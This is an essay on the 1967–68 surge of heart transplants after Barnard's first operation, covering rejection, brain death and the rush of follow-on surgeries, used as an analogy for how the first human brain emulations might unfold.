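# The 1968 rush of heart transplants, the informal moratorium, and what they suggest about the first human brain emulations

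## What are a heart transplant and a brain emulation, and why compare them?

In a heart transplant, surgeons replace a patient's failing heart with the heart of someone who has just died. Christiaan Barnard, a surgeon at Groote Schuur Hospital in Cape Town, performed the first human-to-human transplant on 3 December 1967. Surgeons around the world performed about a hundred more within roughly a year. Most of the patients died within months, and nearly all the teams then stopped performing the operation, although no authority had ordered them to.

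Whole-brain emulation, which does not exist yet, would mean scanning a human brain in enough detail for a computer to run a working copy that behaves as the person did. Several groups could one day be close to doing this at the same time, as several surgical teams were close to transplanting a human heart in 1967. The first attempts might go badly for their subjects, and whoever succeeded first would be famous. Emulation might follow the same pattern as heart transplants, with a rush of attempts, a run of bad outcomes and a late halt. One difference is that the patients who suffered when transplants failed were already dying of heart disease, whereas a failed emulation might itself suffer. Whether an emulation could experience anything at all is disputed.

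### The first operation

Coronary disease had left Louis Washkansky, aged 53, bedridden with severe heart failure. He was also a diabetic and a smoker. His doctors had drained fluid from his swollen legs through needles, and the puncture sites had become infected. Brink and Hassoulas (2009), in *The first human heart transplant and further advances in cardiac transplantation*, judge him "far from an ideal recipient by today's standards". Cooper (2018), in *Christiaan Barnard*, writes that Washkansky accepted the operation readily because he knew he had no other way to stay alive.

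On the afternoon of 2 December a car struck Denise Darvall, aged 25, and injured her brain beyond recovery. Her father agreed to give her heart and kidneys. That night the team put donor and recipient in adjoining operating rooms, switched off Darvall's ventilator and waited for her heart to stop. They then opened her chest, connected her to a heart-lung machine (which oxygenates and circulates the blood), cooled the heart and removed it.

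A surgeon can attach a donor heart with only four seams. The heart has two upper chambers, the atria, which receive blood, and two lower ones, the ventricles, which pump it out. The surgeon removes the patient's ventricles and valves but leaves the back of the atria in place, with the great veins still attached. The surgeon then sews the donor's left atrium to the patient's left atrium, the right atrium to the right atrium, and the two large arteries, the aorta and the pulmonary artery, to their counterparts. The American heart surgeon Denton Cooley told the Academy of Achievement that blood flowing back into the aorta enters the heart's own coronary arteries and starts the new heart working.

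Darvall's heart was harder to start. It looked tiny in the space that Washkansky's enlarged heart had filled, and at first it only quivered. Barnard gave it an electric shock, which restored a weak beat. His first two attempts to let it take over from the machine failed, but on the third, at 6.15 in the morning, the blood pressure held.

Within 48 hours, reporters from around the world had arrived in Cape Town, and within three weeks Barnard was on the covers of *Time*, *Life* and *Newsweek*. Cooper says that one newspaper offered $25,000 for the surgical gloves Barnard had thrown in the bin.

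### Rejection and infection

Washkansky improved for almost two weeks. Then shadows appeared on the X-rays of his lungs, and his doctors had to decide what they meant.

The difficulty was rejection, the immune system's attack on a transplanted organ. Cells carry surface proteins called antigens, and the immune system attacks cells whose antigens are foreign to it. Only identical twins have the same set, so a recipient's immune system will almost always attack a donor's organ unless doctors prevent it. MedlinePlus' *Transplant rejection*, a guide for patients, distinguishes three forms of rejection by their timing. A gross mismatch, such as the wrong blood group, can destroy an organ within minutes. Acute rejection comes between the first week and about the third month, and every recipient has some of it. Chronic rejection damages the organ over years.

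Doctors hold rejection back with immunosuppression, which is drugs or other treatment that weaken the immune system. But the defences that attack a donor heart also kill bacteria, so doctors must give enough treatment to protect the heart without exposing the patient to an infection that could be fatal. The treatments available in 1967 were crude. Judging by the index entry for *The operation. A human cardiac transplant* (1967), Barnard's report of the case, the team used azathioprine (which slows the multiplication of immune cells), steroids, the cell-killing drug dactinomycin and radioactive cobalt.

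The shadows on Washkansky's lungs could have meant rejection or infection. If he was rejecting the heart, it might be failing and letting fluid back up into the lungs, and he needed more immunosuppression, but that would make an infection worse. Barnard had learned to manage such patients from David Hume, a transplant surgeon in Virginia who had described a lung reaction that supposedly accompanied rejection. Barnard followed this idea, which later work disproved, and increased the immunosuppression. Washkansky had pneumonia in both lungs, and he died on 21 December, 18 days after the operation. The pathologist found no sign of rejection in the heart.

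Barnard's report appeared nine days after Washkansky died, and its title still described "a successful operation". The surgery itself had succeeded. The stitching was faultless, and the transplanted heart was the last of his organs to fail.

Barnard's second patient, Philip Blaiberg, did far better. Blaiberg, a 59-year-old dentist, received his heart on 2 January 1968, went home on the 74th day and lived a fairly active life for about 19 months. Brink and Hassoulas write that his survival, perhaps more than any other single factor, led to guarded hope that the operation might one day be worth doing. At autopsy the coronary arteries of his new heart were severely diseased. This was chronic rejection, which no earlier heart recipient had lived long enough to show. According to Fine's *Heart Transplantation*, about 30% of recipients still develop such disease, although some 90% now survive the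 first year.

### A beating heart and the question of death

A heart begins to suffer damage as soon as it loses oxygen, so surgeons prefer to take one that is still beating. A severe head injury can permanently stop the brain from working, but the heart generates its own rhythm and can keep beating while a ventilator keeps oxygen in the blood. Doctors call the irreversible loss of all brain function brain death, and from 1968 onward many countries came to accept it as death.

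That acceptance had not yet come in December 1967. American law defined death by the absence of a heartbeat, according to The Conversation's *Chimps, racism and the definition of death*, so a surgeon who removed a beating heart there would legally have been taking it from a living person. South African law was looser and left it to a doctor to declare a patient dead. Many laypeople, and some doctors, believed that a person was alive as long as the heart beat.

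The neurosurgeon Peter Rose-Innes had to decide about Darvall. His daughter Olivia Rose-Innes (2012) recorded his account of that night in *A doctor remembers*. No agreed criteria existed, so he applied three conditions of his own: an injury likely to kill the brain, a complete lack of neurological response, and enough time, which he took to be several hours, to be sure that nothing would change. His department had been withdrawing treatment from patients in this state for a couple of years, but now for the first time a surgeon needed his decision. Rose-Innes kept the heart team out of the room while Barnard paced the passage and looked in through the window in the door.

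Barnard could have relied on that diagnosis alone, but to avoid legal trouble he also waited for the heart to stop, so that he could call Darvall dead by the older standard as well. Accounts differ on how long he waited. Cooper puts it at about six minutes. A medical review, *Challenges to overcome obstacles for pediatric donor heart availability*, gives ten to twelve minutes until the heart stopped and five more before anyone certified death. Joubert (2017), in *Chris Barnard*, notes at least three different accounts, all of which Barnard had approved. Waiting longer made his legal position safer but put the heart at greater risk, and it was blue when the team reached it.

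### What a brain emulation would be

Soon after the Cape Town operation, the Australian newspaper the *Age* asked which organ surgeons would replace next: "Perhaps even, one day in the future, the brain?" *Crossing the Rubicon*, a history of the debates about death in that period, quotes the line. The question was about surgery, but whole-brain emulation would not involve transplanting a brain into anyone.

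*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gave the standard definition of a brain emulation, which is a software model built from a detailed scan of a particular brain's structure, and so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. The word "emulation" comes from computing. A program that emulates an old computer reproduces how that computer worked inside and can therefore run its software, whereas a simulation only needs to produce the right results.

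The distinction has a formal version. Treat the brain as a system with a state x that changes from moment to moment by a rule f, depending on its inputs I, and that produces outputs O from its state:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system simulates the first if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if it also changes state by the same rule, though its states may be labelled differently. A model of a brain would probably fail the strict test, because brain activity is partly chaotic and tiny differences at the start grow large. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard: the model's errors need only be smaller than the random noise already present in a brain. An emulation would still drift away from the original, but by no more than noise might have changed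 the original's own course.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages of the work in detail. Researchers first record activity in the living brain, using electrodes or microscopes that detect active cells. After death, they preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and scan each section in enough detail to show the synapses, the junctions where neurons meet. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from image to image, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. Modellers then write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, adjust them to fit the recordings, and run the whole network on a computer, ideally connected to a simulated or robotic body. Finally, they check the emulation by comparing its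 activity with recordings not used in the fitting, and its behaviour with that of the original.

Scanning of this kind destroys the brain, so the person whose brain was scanned, the source person, would have to be dead before the emulation first ran. A team could switch on a human emulation without understanding how the brain produces a mind. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules by which they interact could be enough, and that researchers might have both without learning how they give rise to consciousness or intelligence.

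A brain emulation is easy to confuse with two existing technologies. The first is the "digital twin" that a developer might make by training a language model on someone's diary. Such a model learns the statistical patterns of the writing and can imitate its style and opinions well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The second is the brain implant, which sits in a living brain that still does the thinking. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that implanted recording chips usually pick up at most about 1,000 neurons at a time. A human brain has about 86 billion. Nobody has yet produced a complete emulation of even a worm, though Schons thinks a human one is likely within the next few decades.

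### Why compare them

Heart transplants and brain emulations are worth comparing because the people attempting them could face similar situations. *Christiaan Neethling Barnard* (Stolf, 2026) reports that by late 1967, three American surgeons had announced that they were ready to transplant a heart or had come close to doing so. Barnard, whom few had considered a contender, operated first and got the world's attention, which he kept even after his first patient died. Everyone could see at once that the heart was beating, but learning to control the immune system, which would determine whether most patients survived, took much longer. The first human emulation could come about in a similar way. A program that spoke in a dead person's voice and knew that person's memories would cause a sensation the day it was switched on, whatever state it was in.

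The comparison is weaker for the person at risk. Washkansky was dying, stood to gain from the operation, and could accept or refuse it. An emulation has no illness for the experiment to cure, and nobody can ask for its consent before it exists. The person whose brain is emulated could agree in advance, but the emulation would experience the consequences.

All this matters morally only if an emulation is someone who can be harmed, and the main technical works leave that question open. Zanichelli and colleagues do not address consciousness. Sandberg and Bostrom rank degrees of success, and they put an emulation whose activity is recognisably that of one particular brain on a different level from one that has subjective experience. They do not claim that achieving the first brings the second. That would require multiple realizability, which means that the same mental state can occur in different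 physical materials. Someone who accepts this will expect a faithful emulation of a person in pain to be in pain, while someone who thinks that experience depends on living tissue will expect the same cries without any suffering. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence for multiple realizability. That inference seems weak, since both views predict the same behaviour from an accurate copy.

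If emulations can suffer, the harm could also be on a larger scale. Each donor heart went to one recipient, and a team that wanted to try again had to wait for another donor to die. A group that had scanned one brain could restart the emulation the same day or run a hundred copies of it.

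## Was the operation ready for patients in December 1967?

Surgeons had been transplanting hearts between dogs for eight years before Barnard operated on Washkansky. They could sew in a heart that worked, but they could not reliably stop the recipient's immune system from destroying it. Surgeons disagreed about whether this was good enough for patients who would otherwise die within weeks. Much of the disagreement was about whether transplanted hearts would behave like transplanted kidneys, which a few hospitals had recently begun to transplant with much better results.

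### The dog experiments

Norman Shumway, a surgeon at Stanford University in California, and his trainee Richard Lower came to heart transplants while studying how to protect a stopped heart during surgery. In experiments on dogs, they found that they could protect the heart by bathing it in ice-cold saline while a heart-lung machine kept the animal alive. As they kept the hearts stopped for longer, the two men began to discuss how to pass the time, according to *A Heart Transplantation Narrative* (Dong, 1995), a memoir by a colleague. Lower tried cutting out a dog's heart and sewing it back in, but this never worked because it left too little of the fragile aorta to stitch. Transplanting a heart from one dog to another let him leave more tissue on both sides of each seam, and in December 1959 a dog recovered from the operation and lived for about a week. Lower called the operation a "technical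 stunt" because he knew that rejection was still unsolved.

*Laboratory and Clinical Studies of Cardiac Transplantation* (Lower, Kemp and colleagues, 1969) summarised the decade of work that followed. Dogs that received no immunosuppression lived for 4 to 21 days and behaved almost normally until rejection killed them. Their new hearts often pumped weakly for the first day or two and then worked well, even under stress. Dogs also managed without the heart's nerves, which surgeons had to cut and could not rejoin. Surgeons had worried about this, but a heart sets its own rhythm and also speeds up in response to adrenal hormones in the blood. In most dogs, some of the nerves grew back within a few months.

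To keep the dogs alive longer, the team had to catch rejection early. The most reliable warning was a drop in the height of the main spike on the electrocardiogram, the recording of the heart's electrical activity. When they saw this, they gave high doses of azathioprine and a steroid, then cut the doses back to limit infection. A few dogs lived for more than a year. In October 1967 Lower showed a surgical convention a film of one still wagging its tail 15 months after the operation, according to the Heart of Cape Town Museum's *The Heart Transplant Timeline*.

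That dog was exceptional. In *Human cardiac transplantation*, the Houston heart surgeon Michael DeBakey (1968) put three-month survival among animals at only about 20%. Lower and his colleagues found that 25 to 30% of acute rejection crises were hard or impossible to control with drugs, and an animal could have several crises. If each crisis carried the same independent risk, only 34 to 42% of animals would get through three crises without one that was hard or impossible to control. Animals that needed high doses of the drugs for long periods often developed infections.

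Every dog that survived past three months also had some thickening in the lining of its coronary arteries, and in some of the longest survivors a few were nearly blocked. Cooper writes that this disease was "hitherto unknown" when it killed Blaiberg, but Lower had presented the dog findings in 1967. Lower and his colleagues hoped that matching donors to recipients more closely, along with a new treatment called antilymphocyte globulin (horse antibodies against the white blood cells that attack a graft), would make both kinds of rejection milder in humans.

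The surgery had advanced faster than the immunology because it was easier to practise. A surgeon can see whether a seam leaks and knows within the hour whether the heart will pump, and the same few seams work in every patient. Rejection begins days later and differs with each pairing of donor and recipient. The drugs of 1967 weakened the whole immune system, and the matching tests missed many incompatibilities. Lower's first human patient, in May 1968, had an excellent match by the best test available but died of rejection within a week. The dog results do not support the account in Stolf's *History of Heart Transplantation* (2017), which describes the diagnosis and treatment of rejection as apparently solved in the laboratory by the mid-1960s, leaving only ethical and legal questions.

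### The meeting at O'Hare

On 28 December 1967, a week after Washkansky died, Donald Fredrickson brought a group of leading surgeons together at O'Hare Airport in Chicago. Fredrickson directed the National Heart Institute, the US government's funder of heart research. According to a photograph caption from the National Library of Medicine, he wanted to know how likely further transplants were and which problems remained. Nearly all of the Americans held grants from his institute. Barnard, his teacher David Hume, and Shumway attended, but Lower is not on the list of those present.

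DeBakey sent Fredrickson his impressions two days later (*Letter from Michael E. DeBakey to Donald S. Fredrickson*, 1967). About half the surgeons had said they did not expect to transplant a human heart within the next year. DeBakey concluded that the group did not generally agree that the operation was acceptable as treatment, although views had begun to converge once they tried to define which patients might need it. He thought most centres would screen patients so strictly that each would do fewer than six transplants in the coming year.

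About fifteen surgeons from outside the institute attended. If half of them had done up to five transplants each, the total would have been about 40 at most. Surgeons worldwide performed about a hundred in 1968. DeBakey was estimating what careful centres would do if they chose their patients one by one, and he left out hospitals where no one had yet considered doing transplants.

The surgeons mostly agreed that more money was needed for research on rejection, for animal work and for some trials in patients, at about $20,000 a case. DeBakey also used the letter to press for an artificial heart, which he had been working on for years and regarded as the likely long-term answer. This gave him a reason to stress the weaknesses of transplantation, but his main argument about them was sound.

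### Would hearts behave like kidneys?

That argument concerned what happens when a graft begins to fail. A patient can survive several attacks of rejection on a transplanted kidney, even if the attacks destroy half of its function. A heart that loses part of its muscle may no longer pump enough blood to keep the patient alive. If a kidney fails completely, an artificial kidney can do its work until surgeons find another donor. In 1967 no machine could do the same for a heart patient.

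This also changed what doctors could do about infection. If a kidney patient developed pneumonia, they could stop the immunosuppression, let the body reject the kidney and return the patient to dialysis. Washkansky's doctors could not do the same, because he would die if his body rejected the heart.

Even so, the kidney results were the best reason for optimism. DeBakey wrote in his 1968 editorial that, until recently, only 21% of patients given a kidney from an unrelated donor had survived a year. Within the past year, a few centres had reported figures as high as 95%, using better matching and drugs combined with antilymphocyte serum or globulin. He also noted that animals had done much worse with kidney transplants than people had. If the same was true of hearts, the dogs' poor survival might understate how well patients would do.

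The inference was reasonable, but surgeons discovered a flaw in it only after they had operated on people. Chronic kidney failure leaves waste products in the blood that weaken the immune system. Lower and his colleagues came to think that heart patients had stronger immune defences than kidney patients and so needed more immunosuppression, at least in the first weeks. They admitted they had not appreciated this early on. The effect of kidney failure on immunity may also explain part of the gap between human and animal kidney results, since a laboratory animal would usually have been healthy until shortly before its operation.

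DeBakey himself was cautious about the comparison. Some researchers believed that rejection of a heart would be easier to suppress than rejection of other organs, but he wrote that no clear evidence supported this. The results in dogs proved closer to what happened in people. Of the first hundred human recipients, only 20 were still alive when at least six months had passed.

### The argument from imminent death

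A treatment with poor odds can still be worth trying if the patient has nothing to lose. DeBakey accepted this argument for patients who seemed about to die and had no other treatment, so long as a working heart might save them. Lower and his colleagues reported that patients at Stanford whom Shumway's team accepted for a transplant, but never found a donor for, lived four weeks on average and twelve at most. Candidates as a whole would probably have lived a little longer than that average without a transplant, because those who survived longer had more time to find a donor. Still, compared with a prognosis of about a month, even the dogs' one-in-five chance of reaching three months was not obviously worse.

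Doctors could be wrong about who was dying. *Time* magazine's report on the Cape Town operation described a patient whom James Hardy, a surgeon in Mississippi, had considered for a transplant some years earlier. The man seemed to be dying after a heart attack but unexpectedly recovered enough to go home. If Hardy had found a donor in time, he would have removed a heart that was going to recover. A transplant ended any chance, however small, that the patient's own heart would recover.

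The argument also set no limit on how many operations surgeons should do or who should do them. It applied equally to a patient in a hospital that had studied rejection for years and to one in a hospital that had never treated it. DeBakey proposed restricting the operation to teams with long experience of heart transplants in animals and kidney transplants in people. He warned surgeons not to exploit, for purely experimental purposes, a desperate patient's willingness to consent to almost anything.

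### Was Barnard prepared?

Barnard had three American rivals. Adrian Kantrowitz, in Brooklyn, had transplanted hearts in 411 dogs, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *The Man Behind America’s First Heart Transplant* (2017). He planned to operate on infants, hoping that their immature immune systems would be slower to reject a heart. Lower had moved to Richmond, Virginia, where in May 1967 he put a heart from a human corpse into a baboon to see whether it would work. Stanford Medicine's *Magical moment* recounts that Shumway's team announced on 20 November that they were ready to operate on a person. They had identified a possible patient in October, but the patient died before they found a donor.

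The legal definition of death was a large part of what held the Americans back, so their delay doesn't show that they thought the operation premature or that Barnard rushed in. They had to wait for a donor's heart to stop, and Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *50 Years of Heart Transplants* notes that the wait usually made the heart unusable. Twice in the summer of 1966, Kantrowitz was about to operate, but the donor's heart failed first. Lower does seem to have been more cautious, since he refused when Hume urged him to use a donor whose blood group did not match the patient's. Still, all three were preparing to operate with much the same knowledge of rejection that Barnard had.

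Barnard was well prepared for the surgery itself. He had trained in Minnesota, one of the few places then doing open-heart operations, and then built a successful heart unit in Cape Town. Cooper rates his results with one complex birth defect as probably the best in the world. In 1966 he spent three months in Richmond, learning immunosuppression from Hume and watching Lower transplant hearts in dogs. Liebson writes that by October 1967 Barnard had transplanted hearts in at least 50 dogs himself. That month he also did his first kidney transplant, on a woman who lived for another twenty years. According to the Western Cape Government's account of the period, he also told his hospital's chief cardiologist, Velva Schrire, that month, "We have the team and we know how to do it."

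According to the museum's timeline, Barnard's dog transplants in 1967 had "no success", whereas Stolf says they proved he had mastered the technique. Both can be true because, as Cooper explains, Barnard was practising the surgery and made little attempt to keep the dogs alive. He therefore learned far less about rejection from his dogs than Shumway and Lower had from theirs. His one kidney transplant could not make up the difference, and he would have struggled to meet the standard that DeBakey set a few months later.

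The surgical preparation also had gaps. Barnard's two main assistants on the night had never seen a heart transplant, even in a dog, and the team had never rehearsed the operation together. This seems to have done no harm. The fatal mistake came later, when the team misread the shadows on Washkansky's lungs. Brink and Hassoulas acknowledge that the Cape Town team lacked experience in diagnosing and treating rejection. Lower and his colleagues wrote in 1969 that a patient's lungs look clear on X-rays early in rejection, because early heart failure mainly affects the side that pumps blood into the lungs. The shadows on Washkansky's X-rays therefore pointed towards infection.

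A better-prepared surgeon might have recognised this, but Barnard got his mistaken reading from Hume, who worked in the same hospital as Lower. Another year in Richmond might only have made Barnard more confident of it. His early patients also outlived most of those treated elsewhere, which is hard to explain if he was much less competent than his rivals. Barnard was unprepared to deal with rejection, but so, to some degree, was everyone else who was ready to operate in 1967.

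In early 1968, when some American cardiologists were already asking for a pause, Barnard gave a talk in San Francisco entitled "Was Human Cardiac Transplantation Premature?" and answered that it was not. *Time* reported that he conceded he had not saved Washkansky's life, but said he had relieved the suffering of Blaiberg, who could now shave and sit up to feed himself. This was a good answer about Blaiberg, but other surgeons could not learn from it what to expect for their own patients.

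Some of them had changed their minds well before Blaiberg's operation. In Brazil, the surgeon Euryclides Zerbini had twice considered proposals to transplant a heart and judged the idea premature. Stolf writes that Zerbini began meetings to prepare his team on 4 December 1967. Washkansky had received his new heart only the day before, too recently for anyone to have learned from his case about rejection.

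## How did one operation become about a hundred in a year?

By the end of 1968, thirteen months after Washkansky's operation, surgeons had transplanted 103 human hearts. They did 79 of those operations in the last six months, long after anyone could hope to be first in the world. Barnard's success explains why other surgeons began, but not why so many of them did or why a few went on to do ten or twenty.

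### How many operations, and when

The fullest figures come from a Russian series of articles about Vladimir Demikhov, a Soviet scientist who had been transplanting hearts in dogs since the 1940s. Glyantsev (2021), in *Phenomenon of Demikhov*, counts 24 human transplants up to 2 July 1968 and 134 up to 1 June 1969. In a later article under the same title, Glyantsev, Shabunts and Chernenko (2022) give 101 operations for 1968, 47 for 1969 and 17 each for 1970 and 1971. With the two operations of December 1967, these add up to the 184 that they report for the whole period. Subtracting each running total from the next gives the pace of the rush:

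| Period | Operations | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 1967 to 2 July 1968 | 24 | 3.4 |
| 3 July to 31 December 1968 | 79 | 13.2 |
| January to May 1969 | 31 | 6.2 |
| June to December 1969 | 16 | 2.3 |
| 1970 | 17 | 1.4 |
| 1971 | 17 | 1.4 |

Other sources give slightly different totals for 1968. *Cardiac transplantation at The Cleveland Clinic Foundation* (Stewart, Govier and colleagues, 1988) gives nearly 100 operations in the year after the first. *Evolution of heart transplantation since Barnard's first* (Javier, Javier Delmo and Hetzer) gives 102, Columbia University Irving Medical Center gives 104, and *Heart transplant moratorium*, by the sociologists Fox and Swazey, gives 105. None explains what it counted, but small choices would be enough to explain the differences. Adding the two operations of December 1967 to a count of 101, for example, gives 103. A historian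 could also include or leave out the cases in which a few surgeons tried animal hearts, gave the same patient a second heart, or transplanted a heart together with the lungs.

The larger differences between published totals arise mostly because the counts end on different dates. Time's *Transplants*, written after Blaiberg died in August 1969, gives 143 operations. Medical Dialogues gives 150 for 1968 and 1969, which matches Glyantsev and colleagues' figures if the two operations from December 1967 are added to them. *Heart Transplant* (Masarone, Gravino and colleagues, 2025) gives 166 for 1968 to 1970, one more than the sum of the yearly figures. South African History Online gives 178 by October 1971. All of these fit a single running total that reached 184 at the end of 1971.

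The number of teams is less certain. Glyantsev puts it at about 45 by June 1969, Medical Dialogues at 50 by the end of that year, and Glyantsev and colleagues at 59 clinics by January 1972. Masarone and colleagues give 64 teams in 24 countries for 1968 to 1970. *Kalp nakli*, a Turkish reference page, quotes a 2009 conference paper by Kate Elzinga that gives the same figures for 1968 alone, with 107 operations. Sixty-four teams in 1968 is hard to believe if only about 45 had operated by the following June. Someone probably copied the team total for several years into a sentence about 1968.

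Sources also disagree on how many countries performed heart transplants in 1968. Glyantsev and colleagues attribute 54 of that year's 101 operations to the United States, 14 to Canada, 10 to France, 2 to South Africa and 21 to sixteen other countries. They include Poland, Germany and Switzerland among the sixteen, but Masarone and colleagues date the first transplants in those three countries to between January and April 1969. Removing the three leaves 17 countries, while Javier and colleagues count 14.

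Most teams did very few operations. By June 1969 Cooley had done 20. *La transplantation cardiaque* (1970), the proceedings of a world symposium held in Montreal that month, contains reports on 14 patients at Stanford, nine operations at the Montreal Heart Institute and five in Cape Town. DeBakey had reported ten. These five teams account for 58 of the 134 operations. The remaining 40 or so teams did the other 76, averaging fewer than two each.

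Nobody was collecting results centrally during the rush. John Bergan and Donald Kayhoe, who helped to set up the first working registry of heart transplants, described at the Montreal symposium how it began. They wrote that the quickening pace of operations had made clear the need to "compare experiences and avoid duplication of error". The American College of Surgeons approved the idea in June 1968, but the planners did not meet to settle the details until January 1969, after the busiest months were over. Surgeons had done more than a hundred transplants by the time the registry was working. Barnard had also offered to run a registry after 13 teams met in Cape Town in July 1968, and he sent out questionnaires before standing aside for the American project.

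### The end of the race to be first

The first human heart transplant was a priority race, a contest in which most of the credit goes to whoever does something first. In December 1967 *Time* reported that teams at more than 20 medical centres had been ready to do the operation. According to the Heart of Cape Town Museum, Barnard came within hours of operating on 22 November, two days after Shumway announced that he was ready.

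Barnard ended that race on 3 December, so every later operation was a follow-on attempt, meaning one made after someone else had been first. Such attempts made up almost the entire rush of 1968, even though surgeons who had lost the race might have been expected to lose interest.

The earliest transplants were still partly due to the race, as the first five in humans were all done by three surgeons who had been trying to be first. Kantrowitz operated on an infant in Brooklyn on 6 December, three days after Barnard's first transplant. Barnard operated on Blaiberg on 2 January 1968, and Shumway did his first human transplant on 6 January. Kantrowitz did another that month, as *A Pioneer of Cardiothoracic Surgery* recounts.

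The pace then dropped, and surgeons did only three more operations before 3 May. These included one in India on 16 February, where the new heart failed after three hours, and Europe's first, which Christian Cabrol did in Paris on 27 April. On 3 May, Cooley operated in Houston and Donald Ross in London. By 12 May the world total had reached 14, with six operations in ten days after eight in the previous five months.

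The first heart transplanted in Cape Town worked, but the gap suggests that this was not enough to set off the rush immediately. Blaiberg's survival may have done more, since he went home in mid-March and the new teams began operating about six weeks later. But many of those teams had made no plans before December, so they would have needed the months in between to prepare anyway.

### São Paulo and Bratislava

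The heart surgeons in São Paulo were one such team, although their hospital had some earlier experience with heart transplantation. Stolf (2024), in *Reflections Upon 55 Years of the First Human Heart Transplant in Brazil*, recounts that the surgeon Euclydes Marques and a group of medical students transplanted hearts in 30 dogs between 1962 and 1964. The hospital had turned down two proposals for a human operation, one made to the head of thoracic surgery and one at a meeting of the cardiology department.

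Zerbini began meeting with his team the day after Barnard operated. Over many sessions, they worked out how to choose donors and recipients, preserve the heart and suppress the immune system. They had no immunologist, so a blood specialist took on that role. On 26 May 1968, nearly six months after they began, they did the first heart transplant in Latin America.

The team spent six months planning and took the practical problems seriously. But rejection was still as hard to control as it had been at the time of the earlier refusals. Barnard had shown that a respected hospital could attempt the operation and be praised for it, which may have mattered most to a department that had twice hesitated.

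The patient, João Ferreira, became famous throughout Brazil as João Boiadeiro, or João the cattle drover. He died of rejection after 28 days. Zerbini did two more transplants, and then nobody in Brazil did another until 1984.

In Bratislava, Czechoslovakia, Karol Šiška's team also prepared for some time. Glyantsev quotes newspaper reports that three patients had waited for a heart during the previous two months and died before a donor could be found. On 9 July 1968 the team operated on a woman of about 50 with a diseased valve, having decided that a transplant would be less dangerous for her than valve surgery. The new heart beat well, but the seams bled and she died soon afterwards.

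This was the 25th human heart transplant and the first in the Eastern bloc. The American press paid more attention to the second fact. A Pittsburgh newspaper reported the operation that evening and the patient's death the next day, under a headline that called her the first "red transplant". Another American paper remarked that Soviet doctors seemed to be shying away from the operation.

Soviet surgeons had reasons to wait. In January 1968 their health minister, Boris Petrovsky, said they were studying heart transplantation "systematically and very carefully". He wanted to concentrate on an artificial heart because nobody had solved the problem of rejection. Soviet rules also made it harder to use donors' hearts. The country did not recognize brain death, and doctors had to wait half an hour after declaring a patient dead before they could begin a forensic autopsy, which the law required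 for most accident victims.

Soviet restraint was only partial. Alexander Vishnevsky, a leading Moscow surgeon, transplanted a heart with a team of military doctors on 4 November 1968, and the patient died shortly afterwards. Several other groups had been preparing for the operation with animal experiments. But Soviet surgeons completed only one more human transplant before 1972. Over the same years American surgeons did 118, nearly two thirds of the world total.

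### Cleveland

The Cleveland Clinic was better prepared than most. It already transplanted kidneys, made its own antilymphocyte globulin and had a laboratory to test how well donors and recipients matched. Its surgeon René Favaloro had pioneered coronary bypass surgery there in 1967. In April 1969, Favaloro, Effler and colleagues described the clinic's first case in *Heart transplantation*.

The patient, a 49-year-old man with failing heart muscle, had come to the hospital in March 1968. In May he returned so ill that his doctors thought he was dying, but intensive treatment helped him so much that they were amazed. He went home in June, stayed in bed and had several more attacks of heart failure. On 4 September the surgeons gave him the heart of a 25-year-old woman.

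The case shows how simple the surgery could be for an experienced team. The operation took about two hours, including 35 minutes to sew in the heart. The surgeons followed Shumway's general method but cut the right atrium in a way Barnard had published, which avoided the heart's natural pacemaker. They wrote that the technique posed no unusual difficulty "to a well-organized surgical team". They had more trouble with a wire they had placed on the heart in case it needed pacing, which tore a small artery and forced them to reopen the chest the next day.

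The laboratory put the match between donor and recipient in the lowest of four grades, but the donor was failing and the blood groups were compatible, so the surgeons went ahead. On the ninth day, the electrocardiogram suggested rejection. They increased the steroids, the reading returned to normal, and the patient went home on the 22nd day.

The surgeons justified the attempt by citing animal experiments and Barnard's "recent successful clinical results", which were chiefly Blaiberg's case. They also admitted that the size of the rejection problem "remains largely unknown". They argued that two committees should assess each donor and each recipient independently of the surgeons, and that only hospitals with experience of kidney transplants and open-heart surgery should do the operation. The Cleveland team met this standard but still had very little evidence about how long its patients might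 live.

Surgeons at the Cleveland Clinic operated on a second patient, a man of 21, on 16 December 1968. He died of rejection six weeks later. Stewart and colleagues count three heart transplants at the clinic that year, although the report of April 1969 mentions only these two. The clinic did its next one in 1984. Its history still lists the 1968 operation as one of the first in the United States.

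### Houston

Cooley performed more transplants than any other surgeon during the rush. He did his first on 3 May 1968, and several of his patients did well. When surgeons met in New York later that year, seven of his recipients were alive, according to *Time*. Glyantsev and colleagues write that in mid-1968 he predicted that heart transplants would be everyday operations in the 1970s.

The early results also persuaded his colleagues. James Nora, a cardiologist on the team, later said the results had been so encouraging that the team thought it had somehow overcome the body's rejection of foreign tissue. The mistake was easy to make because rejection could take weeks or months to kill a patient. A surgeon who operated often could therefore have many living recipients at once, even if few of them would live for a year.

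After 12 transplants, Cooley also expanded the list of conditions that might qualify a patient for the operation. The additions included some rare diseases that damage the heart along with other organs, and birth defects that surgeons could not repair. He tried transplanting a sheep's heart into one patient and a heart and lungs together into a two-month-old baby, but both attempts failed.

Two Soviet reviewers in the early 1970s blamed Cooley's results on a lack of interest in immunology. Glyantsev and colleagues disagree, and the record at least partly supports them. Cooley used antilymphocyte globulin from the start, following the liver surgeon Thomas Starzl, and drew up a list of signs for detecting rejection early. He took rejection seriously but believed he could get around it by operating on more patients and improving as he went.

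As more of Cooley's patients died, Nora begged him to stop. When Cooley was preparing for another transplant, Nora asked him to at least wait for a better match. Cooley answered that he had promised the patient's family. He had done 20 transplants by June 1969, and he did only a couple more.

DeBakey, working in the same city, had expected at the O'Hare meeting that most centres would do fewer than six transplants in the coming year. His own team began at the end of August 1968 and did ten by January 1969. He met his own standard for experience with kidneys and animals, but he had overestimated how selective even a careful centre would be. Together, the two Houston surgeons did at least 30 of the world's 134 transplants up to June 1969, more than a fifth.

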